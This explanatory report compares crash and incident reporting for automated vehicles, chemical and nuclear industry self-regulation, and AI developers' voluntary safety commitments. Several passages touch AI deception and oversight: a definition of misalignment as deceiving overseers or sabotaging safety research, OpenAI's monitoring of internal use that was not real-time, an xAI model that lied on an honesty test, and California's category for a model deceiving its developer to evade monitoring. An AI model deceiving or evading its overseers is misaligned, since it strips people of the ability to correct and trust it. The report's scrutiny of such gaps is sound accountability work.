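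Waymo also says that its vehicles behave better around school buses than human drivers do. Human drivers do often pass stopped school buses. Five other vehicles passed the same bus in the January incident, and School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin district recorded thousands of violations in the 2025–26 school year, mostly by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo taxis, so these totals cannot show which is safer. Even a lower violation rate would not excuse a violation, because the law requires every driver to stop. And unlike one person's bad driving, a fault in a single software release can change how a whole fleet behaves.

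### Cameras, a clear rule and the crash-reporting order

The school bus rule made the pattern unusually easy to recognise, because a video can show whether the stop arm is out and whether a car drives past. It is much harder to judge whether an air bag should have deployed, because that depends on the car's speed, the point of impact and how quickly the car slowed down. The videos also gave the school districts evidence that did not depend on Waymo's willingness to report.

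NHTSA's Standing General Order 2021-01 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on 28 January, and NHTSA opened an investigation.

The order was much less useful for the school bus incidents, because none of them involved a collision. NHTSA had to ask Waymo separately for videos of incidents that the company did not have to report under the order. Dozens of near misses around children could fall below the order's reporting threshold, even though it ensured a record of one crash with minor injuries.

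Federal crash reporting later became less transparent, which critics say could make trends in malfunctions harder to detect. The Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, defended the change as an efficiency measure that would make US companies more competitive. According to School Bus Fleet, the change could benefit Tesla, which accounted for more than 800 of the 1,040 self-driving crashes reported in one year. Tesla's total also has to be judged against the size of its fleet, since more than three million Teslas have the company's driver assistance software, about a thousand times the number of vehicles in Waymo's recall.

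### Tesla and the missing reports

Tesla's driver assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), can control the car, but a human driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This makes a pattern of traffic violations harder to attribute than it was with Waymo. If a Tesla runs a red light, investigators need to know whether the system was on, what it did and whether the driver had time to correct it. In March 2026, NHTSA was still investigating red-light violations by cars with the system, according to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026).

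Another investigation of the same system shows how a case moves between stages. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or dust. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. The preliminary evaluation had taken about 17 months, more than twice the eight-month target. By then NHTSA knew of nine crashes, including one that killed a pedestrian. In the crashes it reviewed, the system had not detected that its cameras' view was impaired, or had not warned the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla told NHTSA that newer software would have prevented three of the nine crashes.

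There may have been more than nine. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes this passage and notes that NHTSA is separately investigating significant delays in Tesla's crash reports.

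Late or missing reports can themselves be a systemic lapse. If a company's records repeatedly fail to identify crashes, its processes are faulty, even if nobody there intends to hide anything. Late reporting can also be easier to prove than a vehicle defect, because investigators need only the deadline and the dates when the company learned of each crash and reported it. Missing reports are harder to detect, so the regulator has to compare the company's filings with other evidence.

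In late 2011 or early 2012, NHTSA staff contacted another manufacturer because its routine reports did not match what it had said about deaths and injuries in an air bag recall. The agency took no enforcement action until October 2014, when the manufacturer admitted that it had left out about 1,700 death and injury claims. NHTSA had the power to inspect manufacturers' records to check their reports, but officials told the DOT Office of Inspector General that the agency had never used it. The director of the defects office said it relied on the "honor system".

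A maker of recreational vehicles went unpunished for even longer. NHTSA discovered in November 2004 that the company was not filing required reports, including those on deaths and injuries, but did not open an investigation until September 2014. The company blamed internal miscommunication and a software failure for more than ten years of missing reports.

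## How public records have tested voluntary industry pledges

NHTSA can demand a car maker's records and fine it for withholding them. Outsiders usually have no such power over voluntary pledges, such as AI developers' safety promises, but they can sometimes test a pledge against records that companies must file for another reason. Economists have done this with the US chemical industry's Responsible Care programme, using a government database of toxic pollution.

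### What chemical companies promised

The chemical industry's main trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched Responsible Care in 1989. Earlier in the decade, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most of the public did not distinguish between chemical companies, so an accident at one damaged them all.

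Every member of the association had to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that the codes specified practices but not results. The pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste and releases without specifying an amount. A company could comply by phasing out a toxic solvent or by using less paper in its offices. Companies graded their own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the grades. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

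Since 1987, manufacturing plants that handle more than a set amount of certain chemicals have had to report their yearly releases of those chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, for a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. Both members and non-members of the association must report, so researchers can check whether members cut their pollution faster than companies that had made no pledge. Researchers cannot use the inventory to prove that a company broke the pollution code, because the code did not set an amount to compare the releases with.

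### Whether members polluted less

King and Lenox used data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms. They compared members, which numbered 130 in 1990 and 160 by 1996, with the rest of the industry.

A pound of one chemical can be far more dangerous than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Federal rules require emergency action after a spill of one pound of arsenic, but for isopropyl alcohol the limit is 5,000 pounds. The weight was 1 divided by this limit, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. For each plant and year, they then calculated:

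relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions expected for a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry

Firms that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same branches of the industry, and they also improved more slowly. From 1990 to 1996, members improved by 0.045 points a year less than comparable non-members. The scores were standardized and averaged across each firm's plants, and firms' yearly changes had a standard deviation of about 0.4 points.

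The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points at non-members and by only about 2 at members. Without that comparison, the programme would have looked like a success, because members could truthfully point to large cuts.

The main weakness of this conclusion is that firms chose whether to join. If the heaviest polluters were the keenest to join, members could look bad even if Responsible Care helped them. To address this, King and Lenox compared each firm with itself before and after it joined or left. Members still improved more slowly, but the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few firms joined or left, so this test relied on little data. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than others did. If Responsible Care led campaigners to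 put more pressure on non-members, as King and Lenox suggest it might have, the comparison would understate its benefits.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms between 1988 and 2001, a larger sample of firms over a longer period. To account for firms' choice to join, they used instrumental variables, which requires a factor that makes a firm more likely to join but does not itself affect pollution at the plant being studied. One such factor was conditions at the firm's other plants. For example, if local regulators press Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining costs Dow less, and if it joins, its Louisiana plant enters the programme too. But pressure in New Jersey should not directly change emissions in Louisiana. The method would fail if Dow copied the cleaner equipment from one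 plant to the other.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The size of that effect is uncertain. In an earlier manuscript, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, the same researchers measured air pollution per employee at 2,735 plants. In a simple comparison, members polluted about 20% more than non-members, but after the researchers corrected for firms' choice to join, the gap shrank to 3–5% and could have been due to chance. The researchers also criticise some of the data that King and Lenox used to estimate plant size. Plants had to report the ratio of this year's output to last year's, and one whose output had fallen by 20% might enter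 0.8, 8 or 80. Neither version of the study found that membership reduced pollution on average.

### The effect of outside certification

The association announced a stricter system in 2002. From 2005, independent auditors had to certify each member, and all members had to complete their first audits by the end of 2007. According to the draft study *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and meeting environmental goals. Certification did not require any particular level of emissions.

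The researchers compared how emissions changed after 2005 at members' plants and at other chemical plants. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. The draft covered 409 plants in the programme and 526 outside it.

The result depended on how the researchers measured the change. In a simple comparison, the gap between the average member plant and the average non-member plant narrowed by about 58,000 pounds. But members' plants started with higher emissions, so the gap in pounds would shrink even if both groups made the same percentage cut. If one plant goes from 200 tons to 100 and another from 100 to 50, both have cut emissions by half, yet the gap between them has also halved. When the researchers compared rates of decline, the average difference was not statistically significant, though there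 were hints of an effect in 2009 and 2010.

The published version, by Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), used data from 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible average effect of certification on emissions. All members came under the new rule at about the same time, so the study cannot separate the effect of certification from that of anything else that changed only for members in those years. Government rules covered 75% of the programme's original activities in 2002, up from 13% in 1988, which left less for a voluntary scheme to add.

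The results on accidents are more favourable. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001, before certification. Using instrumental variables, they estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Matching members' plants with similar plants outside the programme gave an estimate of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the benefit is therefore uncertain, but both methods indicated that members had fewer accidents.

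Certification does not seem to have added to this benefit. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found that certification had no significant effect on the probability or severity of accidents at 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010. This finding is compatible with the other accident study, which measured the effect of joining rather than of adding auditors.

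One possible reason the same programme would reduce accidents but not pollution is that an explosion destroys a company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while neighbours bear much of the harm from routine emissions. A company would then have more reason to follow the safety codes, even if nobody enforced them. If so, a good record on one part of a pledge is weak evidence about the other parts.

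### Nuclear promises without a complete list

Nuclear plant operators make much more specific promises to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). A "regulatory commitment" is an operator's written statement, filed with the NRC, that it will take a particular action. Operators often make one when they ask to change a plant's licence, for example to raise a reactor's power, or when they answer an NRC letter about a safety problem. NRC staff and operators estimated that operators make three to ten commitments per plant each year, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of NRC's Management of Licensee Commitments* (2011).

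Commitments are not legally binding. If an operator breaks one, the NRC can send a "Notice of Deviation", which asks for an explanation and a remedy. If NRC staff consider a commitment essential to public safety, they are supposed to turn it into a legal requirement, such as a condition of the plant's licence.

In 2000 the NRC endorsed guidelines, written by the industry's policy organisation, that leave operators to track their own commitments. The discovery at Davis-Besse in 2002 involved a commitment that the NRC had not followed up. The next year the NRC told its project managers, who handle each plant's licensing, to audit a sample of commitments at every plant every three years. By February 2010, 65 plants had had one audit and 23 had had a second, though most would have been due a second by then on a strict three-year cycle.

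The inspector general found that the NRC had no complete list of commitments, even of those that staff had considered essential when they approved a change to a plant. The commitments were scattered among letters and other documents, and a project manager could not produce a full list for a single plant.

Without a list, project managers found commitments for their samples in different ways. Of the 20 the auditors interviewed, eight searched only the NRC's document system, four used a list they had made themselves, five used both, and three combined the document system with the operator's records. A commitment missing from all these sources could not enter the sample. If operators are also most likely to break the commitments that have been forgotten, the audits would overstate compliance.

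The operator may have the best list of its own commitments. In an audit at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, NRC staff found that the operator entered its commitments in a tracking system that could produce a report on each one, and that its procedure generally followed the guidance closely. This is a good sign, but a regulator that relies on such a system depends on the operator to record every commitment.

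The audits also varied in thoroughness. About half of the project managers said they would not physically check that the operator had done what it promised, though all the branch chiefs interviewed thought project managers should. On one visit, the project manager checked only that the operator had completed the promised action, while on another the project manager also checked whether the operator had updated the related procedures and documents.

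The NRC had not sent a Notice of Deviation over a broken commitment since 2007. This is weak evidence that operators had kept their commitments, because the lists were incomplete and the checks were uneven.

People also disagreed about what a commitment was. Of 33 people from the NRC, the industry and public interest groups, 24% thought the NRC could enforce one. Some NRC staff spoke of "big C" and "small c" commitments but gave contradictory definitions. Of 30 NRC staff, 73% said the agency could not base a regulatory decision on a commitment, yet some staff said they would not have approved a particular change without one. The NRC therefore risks allowing a change because of a promise it cannot enforce. In *NRC Doesn't Know the Meaning of Commitment*, a critical article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Lochbaum (2011) notes that the NRC's own regulations count commitments as part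 of the basis for a plant's licence.

The auditors recommended a checklist of places to look for commitments, clearer instructions on checking that operators had carried them out, and training for all staff who review them. Dingbaum (2013), in *Status of Recommendations*, closed the last of the audit's five recommendations after the NRC reported what it had done, but the closures do not show how many commitments operators were keeping.

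### Confidential review by the nuclear industry

US nuclear operators also have a private system of oversight. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the industry body that surveyed plant workers about safety culture, assesses its members' plants and normally keeps the results confidential. Joseph Rees, who wrote a book about it called *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), considered it highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. King and Lenox use his work to explain why it might have succeeded where Responsible Care did not:

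- INPO had fewer companies to oversee.
- Regulation limited competition between them, so a company had less to gain from neglecting its duties.
- The NRC stood behind it as what Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

INPO had twice shared its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered a shutdown. Operators also have a financial interest in each other's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the owners of all US reactors must contribute.

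INPO's weak point is that it keeps its results private. Plant staff may be franker with reviewers because of this, as pilots are with confidential reporting systems, but outsiders cannot see whether INPO is too lenient or whether a plant keeps failing in the same way. Economists also could not easily repeat the chemical studies. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their manuscript that nearly all firms in other concentrated industries tend to join such a programme at the same time, which leaves no non-members to compare them with. The case for INPO therefore rests on Rees's judgement and a plausible explanation, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of members with non-members.

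### What made a pledge effective

| Pledge | Who checked | What could happen to a company that failed | Evidence of an effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Expulsion, never used | No fall in pollution, probably fewer accidents |
| Responsible Care with certification | Independent auditors, who examined management systems | Loss of certification or expulsion | No further effect found |
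| NRC commitments | NRC project managers, using samples | A request for an explanation, or a new legal requirement | Unknown |
| INPO membership | INPO, with the NRC behind it | NRC inspection and possibly a shutdown | Favourable, but not tested against a comparison group |

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", people independent of the industry who can see how each company performs. The NRC was such an outsider for INPO. In England's earlier system of hospital declarations, the outsider was the regulator, which checked the declarations against other data and by inspection.

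Outside reviewers began checking Responsible Care companies in 2005, but they looked mainly at whether companies had the right systems, and this produced no measurable improvement. Checking results might have worked better, although no study has tested this. The INPO case cannot show which condition matters most, because the small number of firms, the limited competition and the threat from the NRC were all present at the same time.

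Even an informed outsider needs data. King and Lenox studied one of the most closely measured industries in a country with detailed rules on public reporting. They thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many other industries.

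## What counts as a breach of an AI developer's voluntary commitment

Some promises by AI developers are as vague as Responsible Care's pollution code, so nobody could prove that a company had broken them. Others are precise enough to check, but the developer may deny that the promise applied to a particular model, or may have rewritten the promise. Outsiders therefore have to define a breach before they can count breaches.

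### The commitments and their legal force

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments to the White House. They promised, for example, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to publish safety results. Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments, as Wang, Huang and colleagues point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The companies said they intended to follow the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but they did not say whether a state law would count.

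At a summit in Seoul in 2024, the major US developers promised to maintain and follow safety frameworks, according to Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all have one. Gallagher's article presents the findings of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and possible violations of them.

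In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI pledged to do the same, according to the news agency ANI. Later that month, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls, external auditors and board committees. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary.

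California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes some voluntary commitments binding. Major AI companies must publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, as Nolan (2026) explains in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The law defines such risks as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. A company that departs from its published framework can therefore face a penalty, even though no law required that particular promise. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, according to Gallagher.

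SB 53 leaves the content of the framework almost entirely to the company. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that a company need only adopt a plan of its choice, be honest about it and change it when necessary. The developer in effect decides which of its promises become legal requirements, whereas the NRC is supposed to make that decision for nuclear commitments.

### Four questions

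Four questions can help decide whether a developer has broken a commitment:

1. Was the promise specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer kept it?
2. Was the condition that triggers the promise met?
3. Did the developer do what it promised, by the time it promised?
4. Which version of the promise was in force at that time?

Suppose the restaurant chain promises to service the refrigerators every January in any kitchen that serves more than 500 meals a day. A kitchen that serves 600 meals a day and misses the service has broken the promise, unless the chain withdrew it the previous December. The promise does not cover a kitchen that serves 400. If outsiders cannot find out how many meals a kitchen serves, they should record the case as unresolved. Nobody could prove a breach if the chain had promised only to take refrigeration seriously.

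Some AI developers' promises are open to criticism, but an outsider would struggle to identify a breach. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing the development of the most advanced AI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), they would slow or pause only if several companies in several countries, including the US and China, stopped together on terms that all could verify. Neither company defined what would trigger a pause or who would decide when to begin one.

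### OpenAI and the misalignment safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, says this was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The Midas Project alleged that this label obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against misalignment and that OpenAI had not done so. A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging safety research.

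The promise in force was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last updated in April 2025. Its table lists risks in one column and the safeguards each risk requires in another. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" and does not mention autonomy. But the risk column describes a danger that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction.

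OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities. It told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in indirect tests and that OpenAI's internal experts had confirmed this. It also said it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

OpenAI's reading has some support. Under the framework, staff identify how the harm could plausibly happen before choosing safeguards, and a model that cannot act alone for long is less likely to cause this kind of harm. But the framework also lists a model's "lack of autonomous capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. This suggests that OpenAI still needed to write a report on its safeguards and make that case there.

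The case would have been hard to make, because OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. The Midas Project also argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI's own account supports the claim that the safeguards fell short. The company monitored its staff's use of Codex, but not in real time, so the monitoring could not prevent harm. OpenAI accepted that this monitoring would not have been adequate for a report on the risks of internal deployment. Gallagher writes, more mildly, that the measures "may not appear to meet" the required standard.

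Nolan says the complaint is about safeguards missing before the model's deployment, but the framework requires them for large-scale use inside the company. OpenAI has not published how many of its staff used the model, although it described its monitoring of internal use as large-scale.

OpenAI probably broke its promise, going by the plain wording. It published its clarification together with the model, too late to change its earlier promise. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, also thought the documents did not look ambiguous. But no regulator or court is known to have ruled, and in February the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

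### Google and the updated Deep Think

On 12 February 2026 Google released an update to Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult reasoning. Google called it a "major upgrade" in its announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles, according to 9to5Google (2026). Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%.

Google DeepMind had promised in version 3 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* to carry out a further risk assessment if a later version of a model had "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The Midas Project asked Google whether it had published new evaluations. A spokesperson answered that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had carried out further evaluations and that these had confirmed the model was safe to launch.

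Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* gives Google's corrected position. The company did not think the improvement triggered the framework's requirements, but it had done extra testing and would share the results soon.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), which describes the model, reports a full evaluation under the framework, focused on Deep Think mode. The model reached a warning threshold in cybersecurity but none of the framework's critical capability levels.

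Gallagher concludes that users seem to have had access to an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. This is plausible, because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on the same puzzles even in its ordinary mode. But Google does not state in its document which model Deep Think was using on 12 February or when the evaluation took place. Google also describes Gemini 3.1 Pro there as based on Gemini 3 Pro, which fits poorly with Gallagher's phrase "an entirely new model".

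Google's promise was only partly specific, since "meaningful" and "material" leave room for judgement. But Google advertised a major upgrade and a record score, so it would struggle to argue that performance did not materially increase. It is harder to judge whether Google did what it promised on time. The passage commits Google DeepMind to carrying out an assessment but not to publishing it, and allows for assessments both before and after deployment, so the lack of published results on 12 February did not breach that passage. The case against Google would be stronger if it had not yet assessed the model, but the public evidence does not show whether it had.

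Calvin, who also criticised this release, pointed out that such cases give developers an incentive to disclose less. OpenAI disclosed its reasoning and was accused on the basis of what it wrote. If companies that publish nothing escape scrutiny, the most open developers will appear to break the most promises.

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) came out on 17 April. According to the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it introduced "material capability change assessments" to help decide whether a new model version has gained enough ability to need a further risk assessment. This may make the next dispute easier to resolve, but the framework version in force in February applies to the Deep Think update.

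### xAI's deadline and honesty threshold

Elon Musk's company xAI made two promises that outsiders can test much more easily. According to Gallagher, it published a draft framework in February 2025 made up largely of placeholders. A more complete version followed in August, six months after the deadline it had set itself under the Seoul commitments. This was a breach only if the draft does not count as a framework, since xAI would then have missed its deadline.

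The August version set a clear threshold by barring xAI from deploying a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher writes that one week later the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply because the model was designed for coding. Gallagher objects that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on its own, as coding models often do.

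If Gallagher describes the threshold correctly, this is the clearest breach of the four cases. xAI's framework set a numerical threshold, the model exceeded it, and xAI released the model anyway when the framework was only a week old. An exemption for coding models would count only if xAI had written it into the framework before the release.

xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Gallagher says had an "honesty rate of 49%, just below the threshold". This must be a slip for dishonesty, because a model that was honest only 49% of the time could be above the threshold. A score of 49% would comply with the promise, however little comfort that offers. Anyone who recorded both releases as breaches because both models lied often would be counting bad results instead of broken promises.

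### Anthropic and the pause it no longer promises

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to pausing if a model reached a certain capability before the matching safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

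A company can change a promise without breaking it. To show a breach, a critic would need evidence that a model met the condition for a pause while the old version was in force, and that Anthropic carried on anyway. Gallagher offers no such evidence. Revising a framework is also consistent with the Seoul promise to maintain one, though one could argue that the change broke that promise.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave another reason for dropping the pledge. He said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant capabilities, although he did not think the company had made unreasonable decisions as a result. When a promise would be very burdensome to keep, the developer has a strong reason to decide that its condition has not been met. This is a problem because the developer usually runs the tests, but it is also a reason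 to have someone else run them, which would have let Anthropic keep the pledge.

Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. According to Gallagher, this framework is much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. If so, Anthropic could break a detailed promise in its voluntary policy while still following the framework that the law requires.

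The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. A list of breaches would omit these changes, so anyone tracking commitments should record each one separately, with its date and the old and new wording. Otherwise a developer could avoid a recorded breach by withdrawing a pledge shortly before acting against it.

### Scoring companies on the White House commitments

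Disputes over single releases are weak evidence of how well companies keep their promises in general. Wang and colleagues attempted a broader check by scoring all 16 companies that made the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards for reporting vulnerabilities. A company got one point for each indicator that its own public documents showed it had met, and zero for the rest.

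The researchers used only information that companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, searching for it by hand and with an AI tool. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest. If each scorer awarded a point about 53% of the time, they would agree on about half the scores by chance, and kappa would be only about 0.51. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

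The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest, at 13.3%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten companies averaged 40.7%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The text of the study also gives 22.9%, but the average could not exceed 21% with 11 zeros and no company earning full marks on the three indicators.) The weakest single indicator was support for initiatives that help citizens understand AI, on which no company earned the point.

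The study's most debatable choice was to count a lack of public evidence as failure. A score of zero can mean that a company did nothing, that it acted but published no evidence, or that the researchers missed the evidence. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. Companies also have good reason not to describe how they protect their model weights, since the details could help a thief.

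Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that public promises deserve public evidence. Their rule also treats companies alike, because each controls what it discloses. No company met all three indicators on weight security, but each indicator was met by at least one company, so some disclosure must be possible. The rule is a reasonable way to measure accountability but is poorly suited to finding breaches, because a regulator that read the 11 zeros as 11 broken promises could be wrong about most of them.

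The scores can also be too generous. The average for marking AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got full marks. The researchers did the opposite for weight security, where companies that largely do not develop models could score zero. They also gave credit for helpful steps even if a company also acted against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because of its partnerships with child safety groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

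### The AI Safety Index of summer 2026

The Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and covers more than one set of promises. Seven outside experts graded nine companies in six areas, using 37 indicators and evidence up to 3 June 2026. The table shows the overall grades from this edition and the previous one, along with the latest grades for safety frameworks.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Safety frameworks, summer 2026 |
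|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D- |
| xAI | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

The index grades how responsible a company's practices look, not whether the company keeps its commitments. DeepSeek could get an F for safety frameworks without breaking a commitment in one, because it had published none. Anthropic came first overall despite dropping its pledge to pause.

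Some of the evidence has the same weakness as the White House study. The institute cannot independently verify companies' claims and acknowledges that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It surveyed the nine companies to fill some of the gaps, but only five replied.

The choice of judges also matters. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. One of the seven, Sneha Revanur, is president of Encode, whose general counsel had publicly criticised OpenAI and Google over their February releases. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that, like Mistral, release their model weights for others to adapt. These concerns do not make the grades wrong, but a regulator could not use them as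 neutral findings.

The index came out in July, two months before the White House accord and the promises on embedded evaluators. Signing up to either doesn't show that a company is keeping its promises, but both could eventually give outsiders better evidence of that if the evaluators and auditors can publish what they find.

### Why scorecards do not show repetition

A scorecard describes a company at one date, so it cannot show whether a breach recurs. Suppose two developers promise to test every model they release, and each releases ten in a year. The first developer skips the test for its first four models, while the second skips it only for its last. A scorecard based on each company's latest model on 31 December would pass the first developer and fail the second, even though the first broke its promise four times as often. Wang and colleagues used this kind of snapshot for any indicator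 that concerned a particular model, scoring only the company's flagship at the end of 2024.

Repeating the scorecard provides only limited evidence of repeated breaches. xAI's fall from a D to an F shows that the experts thought less of it, but not whether it broke the same promise again. Since the previous edition, the institute had also added two indicators and a new expert, and xAI had, for the first time, failed to return the survey. Each of these changes could affect a grade without any new breach.

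To measure how often a developer breaks a promise, an analyst would need a dated entry for each time the promise applied, including the times the developer kept it. The Midas Project's tracker, Watchtower, comes closer to this than a scorecard does, because it records individual changes and alleged violations. But it concentrates on failures, and an analyst can't calculate the rate of breaches without knowing how many releases each promise applied to.

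Outside trackers can also stop being updated. According to the Future of Life Institute, two other trackers that assessed AI companies' safety practices and claims, AI Lab Watch and AI Safety Claims, were last updated in September 2025. If a company has no new entries since then, it may have kept all its promises, or nobody may have been checking.

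## What AI incident reporting laws and public databases collect

Outside trackers know only what developers disclose or journalists discover. Incident reporting laws in the US and Europe should give governments more information, because they require developers to report certain events directly. But these laws mainly cover events that have already caused serious harm, and the public databases depend heavily on the press. A developer could therefore skip a promised test repeatedly without the lapse appearing in reports to governments or in the public databases.

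### California's critical safety incidents

Under SB 53, developers must report every "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
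- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the clause on deception can cover a near miss, since the others all require harm.

The duty applies to any company that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The company must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The law's penalties for failing to report apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES does not have to review those reports.

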